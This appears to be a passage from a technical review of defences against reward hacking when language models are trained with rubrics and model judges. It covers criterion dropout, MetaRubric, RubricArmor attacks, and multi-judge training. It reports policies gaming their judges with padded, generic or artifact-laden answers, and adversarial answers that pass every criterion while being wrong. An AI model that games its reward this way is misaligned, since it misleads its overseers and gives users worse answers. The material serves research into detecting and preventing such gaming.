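| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping half of the criteria raised scores late in training by 2.0 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7.0 on ResearchQA. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it, since the ResearchQA score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Dropout hardly changed the peak scores. A developer who trained the medical policy without dropout and stopped at its peak would get a score of 31.2, slightly better than the late average of 30.1 with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

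The medical gain could be variation between runs. The researchers repeated only one dropout setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half of the criteria dropped. The two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The ResearchQA gain is better evidence because it is larger and all three model sizes improved at both dropout rates, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score by 0.5 points, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything a good answer needs.

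Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. One RubricHub rubric, about an elbow injury common in small children, has one criterion for stating the ages at which the injury is most frequent and another for giving the same ages as a numerical range in a separate sentence. Ordinary dropout at a 50% rate removes both only a quarter of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six main comparisons. The largest lead came from the setting with repeated runs, though, and ordinary dropout was 1.1 points ahead in the earlier pair of runs there.

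Dropout needs no extra judging, because the judge already grades the whole rubric in one call. But it drops vital criteria as often as trivial ones. In the chest-pain example, telling the user to call an ambulance would earn nothing in about half of the steps. The researchers mention exempting such criteria but didn't test this.

They also tried a variant of an existing method that concentrates the reward by giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. It averaged 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, 1.2 points below ordinary training. Repeated runs can differ enough that this is only weak evidence that reweighting hurts, but it gives no reason to expect a benefit.

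### Rewriting criteria as the policy changes

Dropout can only use existing criteria, so it can't address a fault that none of them covers. Another approach is to write new criteria when new behaviour appears. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. During training, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, compared eight pairs of responses and turned the differences into criteria. The resulting policies scored higher than policies trained on fixed, human-written rubrics or on a judge's single rating.

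The test rubrics were fixed and contained none of the new criteria. If anything, this favoured the policies trained on fixed rubrics, so the result suggests that the other policies learned something useful from the new criteria. But a fixed test rubric can't measure faults it doesn't cover, and those are the faults that new criteria should catch.

*DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics for deep research, in which a model searches the web and writes an answer from what it finds. Fixed rubrics are especially limiting for this task because their writer can't know what the searches will find. *DR Tulu* also instructs the model to support every non-trivial claim with a passage from its search results.

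*MetaRubric* changes the criteria during training and also how a judge awards credit for them. The researchers first tested how much credit depends on an answer's content. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet it, leaving the generic statements. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content thus lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of giving credit by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements did.

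To make credit depend on content, the judge gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1, and the lowest one counts:

$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction}, \text{coverage}, \text{support})$$

Coverage measures whether the answer contains the required information or action, and support measures whether the evidence backs it up. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. A lenient judge might give 0.9 for satisfaction to an answer that only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but its coverage is 0, so it gets no credit. Unsupported claims elsewhere in the answer cap the total reward, and padding can cut it by up to half.

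Between stages of training, criteria gain weight if the policy often fails them, within limits that keep minor criteria from outweighing vital ones. A language model also suggests clearer wording, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The new wording is used only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate check confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

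The clearest test is PubMedQA, which has 500 biomedical questions with answers labelled by human experts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-e2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 44.2 | 48.0 |
| GRPO | 72.4 | 70.0 | 51.6 |
| Best of three other algorithms | 76.6 | 76.6 | 70.8 |
| MetaRubric | 78.4 | 76.8 | 72.0 |

MetaRubric beat GRPO by 6 to 20 points, but other training algorithms achieved most of that gain. Its lead over the best of them was 0.2 to 1.8 points, and with 500 questions, chance alone can shift a score by about 2 points.

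To test whether the improved rubrics were enough by themselves, the researchers retrained Qwen3-4B from the start on the final versions. It scored 9.04 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, below both the full method (13.02) and ordinary GRPO with a rubric that never changed (10.56). The three methods ranked in the same order on a test with dental X-rays. The researchers suggest that the sequence of revisions matters because each one suits the errors the policy is making at that stage. With one run per setting, the differences could also be noise.

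MetaRubric takes a lot of setup. Besides the extra scores, it needs a second version of every prompt with one fact changed, so that a generic answer can't suit both. For most tasks it also needs a bank of multiple-choice questions. A small model tries to answer them using only the policy's response, and its correct answers add to the reward.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Rewriting a rubric during training counters a trick only after the policy has started using it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, RubricArmor, for finding such tricks before the policy uses them. A language model attacks each rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but fails at the task. One example is an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The long ibuprofen answer with the wrong maximum dose would also be a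 successful attack if it opened with the warning.

An attack counts only if the usual judge gives the answer full marks and a second judge, which hasn't seen the rubric, confirms that the answer has a serious defect. Another model call then revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds but stops early if three consecutive rounds produce no accepted change.

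Yang and colleagues measured the effect by checking how often a judge using each rubric picked the better of two answers. The table gives the average over nine test sets, including parts of RM-Bench and RewardBench.

| Rubric | Better answer picked |
|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| Revised after a model described possible defects | 71.7% |
| Revised using answers without deliberate defects | 72.8% |
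| Revised using strong answers, as Zhang and colleagues proposed | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Having a model write a bad answer that actually passed the rubric helped much more than asking it to imagine what could go wrong. On one group of test sets, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the gain didn't come from longer lists. The revised rubrics helped every judge Yang and colleagues tried. On two of the three benchmark groups, GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge, gained the most.

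They then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 real user prompts with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, usually by a narrow margin. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method from Zhang and colleagues had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, 40.0% against 39.6%, but RubricArmor led 33.6% to 31.9% after a correction for answer length. Yang and colleagues describe this as "indirect evidence" that their rubrics reduce gaming. They didn't compare the training judge with a reference judge throughout training, as *Rubric Dropout* did, so it is unclear whether the repaired rubrics delay or prevent a decline.

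A policy that tries thousands of answers may also find exploits that no model would propose as an attack. By default, one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects and repaired the rubrics, so a defect it fails to detect passes through every stage. However, developers pay for the extra model calls only once per rubric, before training, and can reuse the result. MetaRubric's retraining experiment casts some doubt on this advantage, because the most useful criteria may change as training progresses.

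### Penalising known tricks

If developers know how models cheat, they can add rubric criteria against it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this when training models to follow complicated instructions. When the researchers removed these criteria, the model tended to mislead the judge into giving high rewards by writing overlong answers or answers with odd artifacts. With the criteria in place, the answers were more coherent and relevant. This comparison is based on reading examples, so it doesn't show how large the effect was or whether the model found other tricks instead.

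Such a criterion deters cheating less if the reward is a sum, because meeting easy criteria can make up for breaking it, as in the chest-pain example. In the same study, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 58.1 on the AdvancedIF benchmark when trained with an all-or-nothing reward and 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met, although the latter did better on one of the benchmark's three parts. Both runs included the method's added criteria, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of adding them.

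The "universal requirement" that Viswanathan and colleagues added to their checklists works similarly, as does the added criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. All of these depend on the judge applying them correctly, and judges are often worse at finding faults than at finding required content.

A program can penalise length without a judge. *Judging the Judges* trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with and without a length penalty. The penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the HealthBench score on 1,000 prompts rose from 0.296 to 0.314. But this test cut answers off at about 4,000 characters. 43% of the unpenalised answers reached that limit, and some of them probably lost points for being incomplete. The cutoff can affect scores a great deal. A policy trained with another judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.208 in this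 test, where 97% of its answers reached the limit, but 0.322 on a larger test with a much higher limit.

### Using more than one judge

Two judges may have different weaknesses, so a policy should have a harder time exploiting both than exploiting one. *Judging the Judges* tested this with rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. Each judge gave the answer one rating based on the whole rubric, and the researchers tried several ways of combining two ratings.

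The simplest is to average them. A second method gives more weight to the more confident judge. Each judge's rating is the probability-weighted average described earlier, here on a scale from 1 to 5, with a weight of

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance of the rating}}$$

A judge that puts all its probability on a rating of 4 has a weight of 1. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4 has an average rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The combined rating is 3.67, which is closer to the first judge's 4 than to the second judge's 3.

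The third method ignores answers on which the judges disagree strongly. If their ratings differ by more than 1.2 points on the five-point scale, the method sets the answer's reward to the average reward of the other answers in its group. The answer's advantage is then zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

| Judges in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
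| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average, without disputed answers | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, without disputed answers | 0.364 |

Averaging or weighting the judges' scores beat the best single judge only when the researchers also left out disputed answers. GPT-4o-mini had been a judge in training and also graded this test, so the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different company, grade the same answers again. The last policy in the table still scored highest, at 0.355. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone fell from 0.339 to 0.308, which suggests that it had learned to suit its own judge.

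The size of the gain is less certain, because the results varied erratically with how much disagreement the researchers allowed. On a smaller test with Gemini and DeepSeek, training on all answers scored 0.314, ignoring the most disputed 2% scored 0.273, and ignoring the most disputed 5% scored 0.330. There is no obvious reason why ignoring 2% would do so much harm when ignoring 5% helped. Differences between runs could easily exceed the best combination's 2.5-point lead over the best single judge. On GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers averaged five runs, the lead was 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

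A second judge roughly doubled grading time because the system queried the two in turn. But judging a training run with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini cost $4.46, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o alone, and the policy trained with GPT-4o scored only 0.335.

Ignoring disputed answers also discards correct objections. In the bone-marrow example, GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Leaving the answer out stops training from rewarding the mistake, but it also stops DeepSeek's low rating from discouraging it. The researchers warn that the same could happen when only one judge notices a safety risk. The method also can't detect a mistake that both judges make, because they don't disagree. Each run lasted only 100 steps, so the study doesn't show whether a second judge prevents the kind of decline that *Rubric Dropout* measured over 600 steps.

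### What the remedies were tested against

Each study used its own baselines and graders, so their gains can't be ranked against each other.

| Remedy | Compared with | How the results were graded |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping random criteria | The same rubrics in full, and one reweighting method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Adding criteria from comparisons | Fixed human-written rubrics, and a single rating | A language model with fixed rubrics |
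| MetaRubric | GRPO and three other algorithms | GPT-5.5, and expert labels on PubMedQA |
| Attacking and repairing rubrics | Rubrics from other automatic methods | GPT-4.1 after training |
| Criteria against known tricks | The same training without them | Reading examples |
| Two judges | Single judges, including GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini and GLM-5.3-Flash, and known answers on GPQA-Diamond |

Most of the policies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, though Llama 4 Maverick, in the AdvancedIF study, is much larger. Most of the tests were in medicine and science.

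The studies of dropout, MetaRubric, RubricArmor and paired judges did not ask people to compare the trained policies' answers. Instead, people helped create the tests. Physicians wrote the criteria in HealthBench, for instance, but a language model decided whether each answer met them. PubMedQA and GPQA-Diamond don't need a model to make that decision because their questions have known answers. They test whether a policy reaches the right conclusion, but not whether a patient would find a long answer clear or notice the warning in it.
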